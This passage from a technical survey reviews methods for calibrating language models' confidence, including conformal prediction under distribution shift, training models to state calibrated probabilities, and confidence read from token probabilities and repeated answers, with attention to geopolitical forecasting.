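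If a user needs one number, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula

$$\hat p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which yields 62% for the first range and 60% for the second.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the end of the range that matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows beforehand which end that is, so in practice the guarantee is that some calibrated value lies within the range. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* wrongly describes the range as guaranteed to contain the true probability. If a model gives every event a 50% chance and 40 of 99 past events happened, the range is 40% to 41%. That is well calibrated, yet some of those events may have had a 5% chance and others 90%.

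*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applies the method to Meta's Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions and treats a wide range as a sign of low confidence in the estimate. This resembles the confidence level in an intelligence judgment, but the width depends on how many similar forecasts the model has made and how they turned out. A forecast based on one rumour can therefore get a narrow range if the model has made many past forecasts at the same percentage.

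### Sets of answers, claims and numbers

Conformal sets are more useful when there are more than two possible answers. If six politicians might become prime minister, a set of two names rules out four. For longer texts, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto published a method in 2024 that deletes doubtful claims. A program splits each text into claims and gives each claim a confidence. The score of a past text is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims, and the threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. Deleting every claim in a new text whose confidence is at or below the threshold has a 90% probability of leaving no false claims.

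A program can also make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it. "The offensive will begin in the first week of May" can become "in May" and then "this spring". Each step admits more possible outcomes, just as adding answers to a prediction set does. The same guarantee applies, with the same drawback that a report can meet it by becoming too vague to tell the reader much.

Average coverage can also hide low coverage on some kinds of questions. A system with 90% coverage over an equal mix of election and war questions might have 97% on elections and 83% on wars. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated the claim-deleting method on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The method met the target overall but not within each category, while a version that adapts the threshold to the question came close in both.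 *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) states that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions.

Conformal prediction is well suited to forecasts of quantities, such as deaths or refugees. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The share of intervals that contained the true figure ranged from 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Qin and Andriushchenko did not apply a conformal correction, but two other papers describe suitable ones. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) measures how far the truth fell outside each interval and moves both ends of new intervals outwards by the conformal quantile of those distances. If the quantile is 30,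 an interval of 100 to 140 becomes 70 to 170. The same margin of 30 would not suit both a skirmish and a war, so *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) divides each error by the width of the model's interval and widens new intervals in proportion to their width.

### Why exchangeability is doubtful in geopolitics

Exchangeability fails if someone who saw the scores without dates or labels could tell which one was new. In geopolitics, a change of government can cause this by making the model's errors larger or smaller than before.

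Linked events reduce the number of usable cases. Suppose the 99 past questions come from 11 crises, nine from each, and the new question concerns a twelfth. The crises may be exchangeable, but the questions are not, because forecasts about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together. A cautious user would take one question from each crisis. That leaves 11 cases, and the threshold for 90% coverage becomes the highest of the 11 scores.

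Past cases also differ from new ones in how the questions are chosen. Past cases often come from betting markets and have short deadlines, while officials ask questions when something worries them. A threshold set using market questions might not suit a minister's questions, even if the world stayed the same.

Finally, developers replace their models, and the new model's training data may include the outcomes of the old questions. Rerunning the model on those questions then gives scores that are too low, which makes the prediction sets for real forecasts too small.

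### Coverage after a change of model or subject

Even small changes to a model can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept eight small models and the questions the same and changed only the temperature (which sharpens or flattens the probabilities) and the models' numerical precision. *Continual Calibration* (2026) examined fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a new task. The target was 90% in all the tests below.

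| Change after calibration | Test | Coverage without the change | Coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or precision | MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 on average, 0.508 at worst |
| Temperature or precision | CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 on average, 0.789 at worst |
| Temperature or precision | DBpedia-14 (sorting topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 on average, 0.827 at worst |
| Fine-tuning on another task | GLUE, average over language tasks | 0.90 | 0.67 |
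| Fine-tuning on another task | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.87 | 0.34 |

The yes-or-no example shows how temperature can do this. The set included every answer to which the model gave at least 30%, so it included a true answer at 35%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which lowers 35% to about 22%. The true answer then drops out of the set, even though the model still prefers the same answer as before. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of lost coverage. On MNLI, accuracy changed by only two points while coverage fell by 53 points.

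Both papers describe ways to restore most of the lost coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated under every combination of settings and used the highest threshold. This met the coverage target in nearly all tests but made the prediction sets larger. In *Continual Calibration*, a fresh set of 1,000 cases per task reduced the coverage loss to 1.1 points for Llama-3 8B, but resolved geopolitical questions are too scarce to provide sets of that size.

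A change of subject has a similar effect. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrated 16 open models on one subject of the MMLU exam benchmark and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short.

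### Repairs

Lin, Li and colleagues propose a fix that gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to tell old questions from new. Old questions that the classifier labels as new get a high weight in the quantile. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had failed worst, and the sets grew modestly. The method needs a batch of new questions, which an intelligence agency would have, but not their answers.

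Similar questions can still have different answers under a new government, and no weighting based on the wording can detect that. A bound from the same paper makes the problem explicit. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of the weight on past case $i$, and let $d_i$, between 0 and 1, measure how much swapping that case with the new one would change the distribution of the scores. In simplified form,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \pi_i d_i.$$

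If half the weight is on cases with $d_i = 0.1$ and the other half on perfectly comparable cases, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 85%. But nobody can calculate $d_i$ for a real forecast, since that would require the outcomes of the new questions.

Forecasters can also give recent cases more weight, in the hope that the recent past is more like the future. This reduces the effective sample size. If each case counts 5% less than the one after it, 99 cases provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

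Another repair adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the tolerated miss rate for the next question is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the tolerated rate from 10% to 5.5%, which enlarges the next set, and each success raises it by half a point. Over a long run the share of misses approaches 10% without any assumption of exchangeability. The run has to be long, though, and the outcomes prompt, which geopolitical ones often are not. A string of misses at the start of a war can be balanced by quiet months later, when it no longer helps anyone.

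### Tests on armed conflict

There seems to be no preprint that tests conformal prediction on a language model's forecasts of world events. The closest evidence comes from statistical models of armed conflict.

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, predicted monthly conflict deaths in each country from 2000 to 2022, with a target coverage of 90%. About 87% of the country-months had no deaths. Standard conformal intervals covered 92% of all country-months, which makes the method look slightly too cautious, but they covered 98% of those without deaths and only 52% of those with deaths.

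Randahl and colleagues calibrate separately for different outcomes. To decide whether 50 deaths belongs in the prediction set, their method compares it only with past months that had a similar toll. With two groups, zero and non-zero, coverage was 90% in both, but the intervals were wider. These results come from random splits of the data, which mix earlier and later months and so make the cases more exchangeable than real forecasts are. They report similar results when they split the data by time, though coverage was slightly low for extreme outcomes.

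The same idea works for yes-or-no questions, with one threshold for "yes" and another for "no". Without separate thresholds, if one coup question in twenty resolves "yes", a method can reach 95% coverage by always returning {no}, even though it misses every coup. A separate "yes" threshold at 90% coverage requires at least nine past coups, because with fewer, every set must include "yes".

Basarkar and colleagues instead forecast whether a country would be at peace, escalating, at war or de-escalating in each of the next one to six months. They handled the time order by cutting a country's history into blocks that can be rearranged without changing how often one state follows another. If each month depends only on the month before, all these rearrangements are equally likely, and the method rejects a proposed future that looks unusual compared with them. Using data up to December 2024, they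 found coverage close to the target across 86 countries, at every level from 50% to 100%. This is encouraging, but all the countries shared the same few test months, so it is only weak evidence of how coverage would hold up in a worldwide crisis.

In simulations based on the average country, a set with 95% coverage for the next six months contained about 50 of the 64 sequences that the rules for assigning states allow. Basarkar and colleagues also left out countries whose state hardly ever changed. Sweden had been at peace for all 420 months of its record, yet most of the futures in its set involved conflict, and the set looked much the same when they used only six months of data. A history without any change gives the method almost nothing to rearrange, so it can't estimate how unlikely a first war would be.

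## Benchmark experiments on training models to state their confidence

Training tries to correct the probabilities a model states, whereas conformal prediction leaves them unchanged and uses them to produce more reliable output. This line of training work goes back to Lin and colleagues, who in 2022 trained GPT-3 to write its confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems.

Training a model to state its confidence requires a target probability, but marking an answer shows only whether it is right or wrong. Lin and colleagues sorted the problems into types and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target for every problem of that type. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that this assumes all problems of a type are equally hard.

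Later work uses supervised training or reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the developer writes the response the model should have given, including a confidence, and trains the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model states its own confidence and receives a reward, ideally under a formula that doesn't let it gain by misstating that confidence.

### Targets from repeated answers

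Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used supervised training with a target confidence for each question. They asked the model each question ten times and recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. That share is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, because ten identical answers can all be wrong. They therefore set the target to the accuracy of the most common answer across all questions with the same share. In their example, eight matching answers out of ten on MMLU-Pro correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.

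The training text for such a question is the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, and a confidence within five points of 35%. Since the model does not learn correct answers from this text, its accuracy hardly changed, and any improvement comes from the confidence it states. After training, the model needs only one attempt per question.

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three sets of questions and tested it on new questions from those sets. They also trained it on all three sets together and tested it on questions about law, medicine and common misconceptions.

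| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| LegalBench (law), not in training | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), not in training | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
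| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), not in training | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The choice of questions exaggerates the drop on GSM8K. The untrained model nearly always stated 85% to 95%, so an ECE of 0.75 means that it got fewer than a quarter of these school problems right. This is partly because Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of agreement among the model's ten answers to each question, so they discarded many questions on which all ten matched, which left a harder set. They filtered the training questions in the same way, so the model learned how often it is right on an unusually hard mix. On an ordinary mix, the untrained model's stated confidence would have been closer to its accuracy, and the trained model might be too cautious.

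Something like this may have happened on TruthfulQA, which they did not filter and where calibration got worse. ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction, so we can't tell from it whether the model became too cautious. GPT-3 did become too cautious when Lin and colleagues moved it from hard problems to easier ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to report the raw share of matching answers, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC was about as good, but ECE was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.37 on GSM8K and 0.23 on TriviaQA. The share of matching answers was enough to teach the model which answers were less likely to be correct, but calibrating its stated confidence required an answer key, which open-ended questions don't have.

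A further test measured a closely related skill, picking which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on numerical confidences did not reliably improve these comparisons. Training on comparisons did not improve the numerical confidences either, and their average AUROC on law, medicine and misconceptions fell from 0.65 to 0.63. Training on both tasks together worked better than training on numerical confidences alone, with ECEs of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.13 on the three unfamiliar sets. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though, the joint training made the comparisons slightly worse.

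Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate skills. If so, training a model to rate its own answers may not make it better at judging which of two governments is more likely to fall.

### Learning from one marked answer

Asking every training question ten times is expensive. ConfTuner needs only one marked answer per question. A language model writes text in short units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Where the confidence belongs, ConfTuner reads off the probability $q_i$ of each number from 0 to 100 and computes a "tokenised" Brier loss:

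$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. The loss is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. If a given kind of answer is right 67% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67".

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA. The last two columns show the models' average results on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

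| Model | HotpotQA, ECE before | HotpotQA, ECE after | Four other sets, ECE before | Four other sets, ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The models also improved on unfamiliar sets, but at most about half as much as on HotpotQA. Qwen improved least on both HotpotQA and the average of the other sets, and its ECE on GSM8K hardly changed.

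### Models that start out saying 90%

One obstacle to training is that models rarely state low confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidences from three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% were below 50%, and they clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

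Reinforcement learning struggles to undo this because a model learns only from numbers that it tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all the numbers that it might state. Training adjusts an internal score $\eta_i$ for each number, and the size of the push is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

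Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the remaining one. Training then pushes the model towards 30% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two numbers equally often. The same formula applies to ConfTuner, whose expected loss is this average reward with the sign reversed. Computing the loss over all 101 numbers removes sampling noise, but the push towards numbers the model rarely states is still weak, which could be why ConfTuner helped Qwen so little.

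Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using Damani and colleagues' reward, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier term. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly redistributed its stated confidence among a few values it used often, which improved calibration on average. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

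The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). For a question with a 70% success rate, correct responses get a target of 85% and wrong ones 35%, so the average across all 50 responses is still 70%. CalibSFT then picks equally many examples for every target value, so the model practises saying 10% as often as 90%. The model learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not the faulty reasoning.

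Calibration improved for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086. On other subjects, the supervised round alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised AUROC to 0.71.

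### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining the rewards for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. They prove, under some assumptions, that when a model is overconfident, the change that raises its accuracy fastest also makes it more overconfident. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

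On five mathematics tests, DCPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for training on correctness alone. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward gave a similar ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the split from DCPO, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

Two other groups trained the same model with the same methods and got different results. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found that DCPO produced a model 5.0 points less accurate than training on correctness alone, and that the reward of Damani and colleagues produced one 9.9 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues used a wider range of mathematics tests and found that neither method reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the details of a training run at least as much as on the reward.

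DCPO also has a theoretical problem. Its confidence reward penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's success rate with the individual response's mark, much like the targets in CalibSFT. Minimising this difference leads to the median of the targets, not their average. With equal weights and a 70% success rate, the targets are again 85% and 35%, and a model that cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones does best to state 85%. The paper's optimality proof assumes a proper scoring rule, which this reward is not. DCPO's low ECE on mathematics and, in a second set of tests, on programming is therefore an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee.

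### Practice in the prompt

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, stating its confidence in each answer. The game uses a form of the log score. An answer given with 90% confidence gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong, while one given with 99% confidence gains 60 or loses 187. The prompt for each new question then contains a transcript of the game, including a running verdict such as "overconfident", followed by the question and an instruction to think step by step.

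Across four models and three benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from the instruction, which alone lowered ECE to 0.166, while the game alone lowered it only to 0.279. Thinking step by step also raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, and a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where the full method raised accuracy from 13% to 82% and lowered ECE from 0.83 to 0.11.

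OpenAI's o3-mini is probably a better guide to current systems because it already reasons before answering. Its accuracy stayed at 87%, ECE fell only from 0.101 to 0.087, and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Still, the method is inexpensive to run, and a developer could fill the transcript with resolved forecasts instead of trivia. Fifty outcomes would be enough to detect gross overconfidence, but not a bias of five points.

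### From mathematics to other subjects

If training a model on one subject improves its calibration on a very different one, then training on benchmark questions is more likely to improve its calibration on geopolitical judgments. The most cited evidence comes from experiments that train models on mathematics and test them on factual questions.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold the user sets. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and based the reward on it, but the model learned to refuse at about the same rate whatever the threshold was. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which gives the same reward as Damani and colleagues'. On 100 very hard mathematics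 problems, Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.18 when trained with this reward and 0.56 when rewarded for correctness alone.

They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, without further training. The next table shows the result alongside those of Ni and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B. "Before" refers to the untrained model. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE.

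| Training on mathematics | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Damani reward, run by Ni and colleagues | five sets of factual questions | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| DCPO, run by Ni and colleagues | same five sets | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Damani reward, run by Wang and colleagues | eight sets on facts, reading and reasoning | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
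| CalibSFT, then Damani reward | same eight sets | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both measures improve in every row, but most of the remaining calibration errors are large. On SimpleQA, the trained model was right 5.8% of the time but stated an average confidence of roughly 50%. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill" and note that the model's calibration error matches that of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a model that always stated 6% confidence would have had almost no calibration error. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that some skill transferred, because lowering every confidence by the same amount cannot change AUROC.

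*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) uses small linear predictors to estimate the chance of a correct answer, rather than training the model's stated confidence. The predictors read the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and work better when they read them after the model has answered. Reading them before the answer takes less computation, so Kale trained an early predictor to imitate the estimates of a late one. On factual questions, this lowered the early predictor's ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, and the benefit extended to new question sets of the same kind. There was no stable gain from one domain to another, such as from facts to mathematics.

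Other results are evidence against blaming the hidden states. Ni and colleagues trained a small network, CoCal, to read a model's hidden states during reinforcement learning on mathematics. On their five factual sets, CoCal had an ECE of 0.104, far lower than that of either method that trains the stated confidence. A similar network trained only on the finished model's answers had an ECE of 0.176. They suggest that CoCal did better because it learned from mistakes at every stage of the model's training, including the early stages, when mistakes were common. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on factual questions with a predictor inside their training algorithm. It was better calibrated than the stated confidence on the very hard mathematics problems (0.06 against 0.18) but worse on SimpleQA (0.67 against 0.46).

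The difference in baselines is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues compared their model with an untrained one that stated close to 90% confidence on average and was right 6% of the time, so almost any training that lowered its stated confidence would have helped on hard questions. Kale compared the imitating predictor with one that had already learned from marked answers, which left much less room for improvement. Wu and colleagues also trained on about 17,000 problems, while Kale's transfer tests used at most 500 examples.

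The results of Steyvers and colleagues fit this explanation. Of their three unfamiliar sets, ECE fell most on law, where the untrained model was worst calibrated, and rose on TruthfulQA, where it started at only 0.10. Some current models start with a similarly low ECE. In Kale's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.08 on factual questions when it stated its confidence after answering, but 0.27 on logic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.19 on factual questions and 0.29 on logic. The large improvements in this section mostly come from small models that were badly overconfident, and training on another subject may do little for a model that is not badly overconfident.

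CoCal's good result also has limited use here. The method requires access to hidden states, which the companies behind the strongest models do not give to outsiders, and it does not change the model's own statements. An intelligence agency could run CoCal on an open model and print the estimate next to the answer, but the estimate would still be a probability that the answer is correct.

None of these experiments includes a question about the future, and their method of making targets would need changes to work for forecasts. Repeated forecasts of one event all share a single outcome, so their success rate is 0 or 100% however uncertain the event was. Agreement among the answers is no better as a target. A model that assigns a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding may well answer "yes" in all ten attempts, because "yes" is more likely to be correct each time.

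A model can learn from benchmarks when its memory or arithmetic is likely to have failed. That is useful to an analyst who asks it when a treaty was signed or how many aircraft a country has. But a model can recall every relevant fact about the ceasefire correctly and still be unable to predict whether it will hold, and its benchmark training doesn't show how often similar ceasefires fail. Steyvers and colleagues' conversion from agreement to accuracy could in principle supply such a number, if the developer had enough ceasefires with known outcomes to calculate how often a unanimous "yes" was correct.

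## Benchmark experiments on confidence read from a model's behaviour

A user who can't retrain a model, or doesn't trust its stated confidence, can estimate its confidence from its behaviour. The usual evidence is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, whether it rates its own answer as correct when asked to check it, and how often it gives the same answer when asked again. On benchmark questions, each of these gives some indication of whether an answer is right. Agreement among repeated answers is the most popular measure, but it means something different when the question is about a future event.

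### Token probabilities and self-checking

To get one confidence figure from the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, a researcher has to decide which tokens to count and how to average them. In August 2026, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the options on mathematical word problems. They used either the tokens of the final answer or those of the whole response, including the reasoning, and took either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean:

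$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{everything before it})\right)^{1/n}$$

A single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 10%, the ordinary mean is 90% and the geometric mean is 79%.

They also tested two methods that need extra computation. P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The confidence score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Monte Carlo dropout keeps the written reasoning fixed, switches off random parts of the network several times, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens vary.

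The study covered five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of problems. GSMHard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for Llama 3.2 3B:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 82.0% | 25.8% |
| Answer tokens, mean | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.725 |
| Whole response, mean | 0.124 | 0.068 | 0.636 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.597 |
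| P(True) | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.251 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.078 |

A whole-response measure had the lowest ECE in eight of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, dropout in six (including all five on GSMHard) and P(True) in one. The probabilities of the answer tokens are a poor measure of confidence because the answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is wrong.

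The good results for whole responses are less impressive than they look. Adding the ECE of the ordinary mean to the accuracy gives 89% or 90% on all three datasets, which suggests that average confidence stayed near that level while accuracy ranged from 26% to 82%. The measure was well calibrated on SVAMP largely because the model's accuracy there happened to be close to its average confidence. Token probabilities tend to rise during correct responses and fall during wrong ones, but the differences are small.

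Dropout had an advantage over the other methods because Ma, Schell and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and dataset, using 100 marked problems to choose what share of the network to switch off. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rate of 20% gave the best ECE on the GSMHard tuning problems (0.141) but an ECE of 0.576 on those from GSM8K. Part of dropout's success on the hard problems therefore comes from fitting the rate to those problems.

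### Carrying a correction to another dataset

They also fitted explicit corrections using isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which worked well on new problems from the same dataset. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 marked examples were often enough for a large improvement. The next table shows how ECE changed when they applied a correction fitted on one dataset to the other. Negative numbers are improvements.

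| Model | Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | –0.209 | –0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | –0.034 | –0.054 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.242 | –0.011 |

The asymmetry makes sense given how overconfident the models were on each benchmark. Llama's answer-token confidence was about 17 points too high on GSM8K and 62 points too high on GSMHard. A correction fitted on GSM8K therefore reduces overconfidence on GSMHard without removing it, while one fitted on GSMHard leaves the model underconfident on GSM8K. A correction fitted on questions that a model finds unusually hard could likewise leave it underconfident on routine diplomatic ones.

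Applying one model's correction to another model is even riskier. When Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on Qwen's GSM8K answers and applied it to Llama's, ECE rose by 0.658, to roughly 0.82. Llama was right 82% of the time, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero.

### Confidence after long reasoning

The saturation of the final tokens is a practical problem for forecasting systems, because they usually search for news and reason at length before they give a probability. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, confidence based on the tokens of the last step had an ECE of 0.69, no better than the agents' stated confidence (0.66). A simple statistical model that used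 token probabilities from every step had an ECE of 0.03. But its AUROC was only 0.64, so most of the improvement probably came from learning how rarely the agents succeed.

Dai and colleagues found the same saturation on event questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Polymarket. They had open models write a rationale and then answer "Yes" or "No", and used the relative probability of "Yes" as the forecast, a version of P(True). For Llama 3.3 70B, this gave an ECE of 0.265, compared with 0.119 for the probability the model stated in its text. The two methods ranked events about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.655, but the token-based forecasts were too extreme. Their Brier score, also 0.265, was close to their 27% error rate, as expected if nearly all of them were close to 0 or 100%.

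### Agreement among repeated answers

The third approach needs only the model's text, so it also works on models whose developers hide token probabilities. It measures confidence as the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, the same measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for training. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues popularised repeated sampling in 2023, under the name self-consistency, as a way to get more accurate answers, and researchers later began using the share as a confidence estimate.

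Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had sampled, 50 at a time, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Agreement among a model's answers predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89%, but its majority answer was right on only 48% of questions. Among questions with at least 80% agreement, it was right on 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, although its answers agreed less.

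A small check on newer models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the four options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions.

More sampling doesn't solve this. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree. They used some batches of answers to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws from those probabilities. On GPQA the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong majorities, and for five open models it reproduced nearly all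 of it. So the model is often most likely to give a particular wrong answer, and drawing 500 samples instead of 50 only measures that tendency more precisely.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. For free text, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "The talks were in Geneva" and "Geneva hosted the talks" go together. "The talks were in Switzerland" does not join them, because it does not imply Geneva. The version that needs no token probabilities, which *SENECA* (2026) lists among the established methods, then calculates the entropy from the share $f_g$ of answers in each group:

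$$H = -\sum_g f_g \ln f_g$$

If seven of ten answers mean Geneva, two Vienna and one Doha, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A researcher still needs marked answers to work out how often an answer with an entropy of 0.80 is correct, because entropy is not a probability.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied between samples and errors that were the same in every sample. With 15 samples per question, the method distinguished correct answers from inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For consistent errors, AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about the level of guessing. That is almost true by definition, since a consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, while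 inconsistent ones did.

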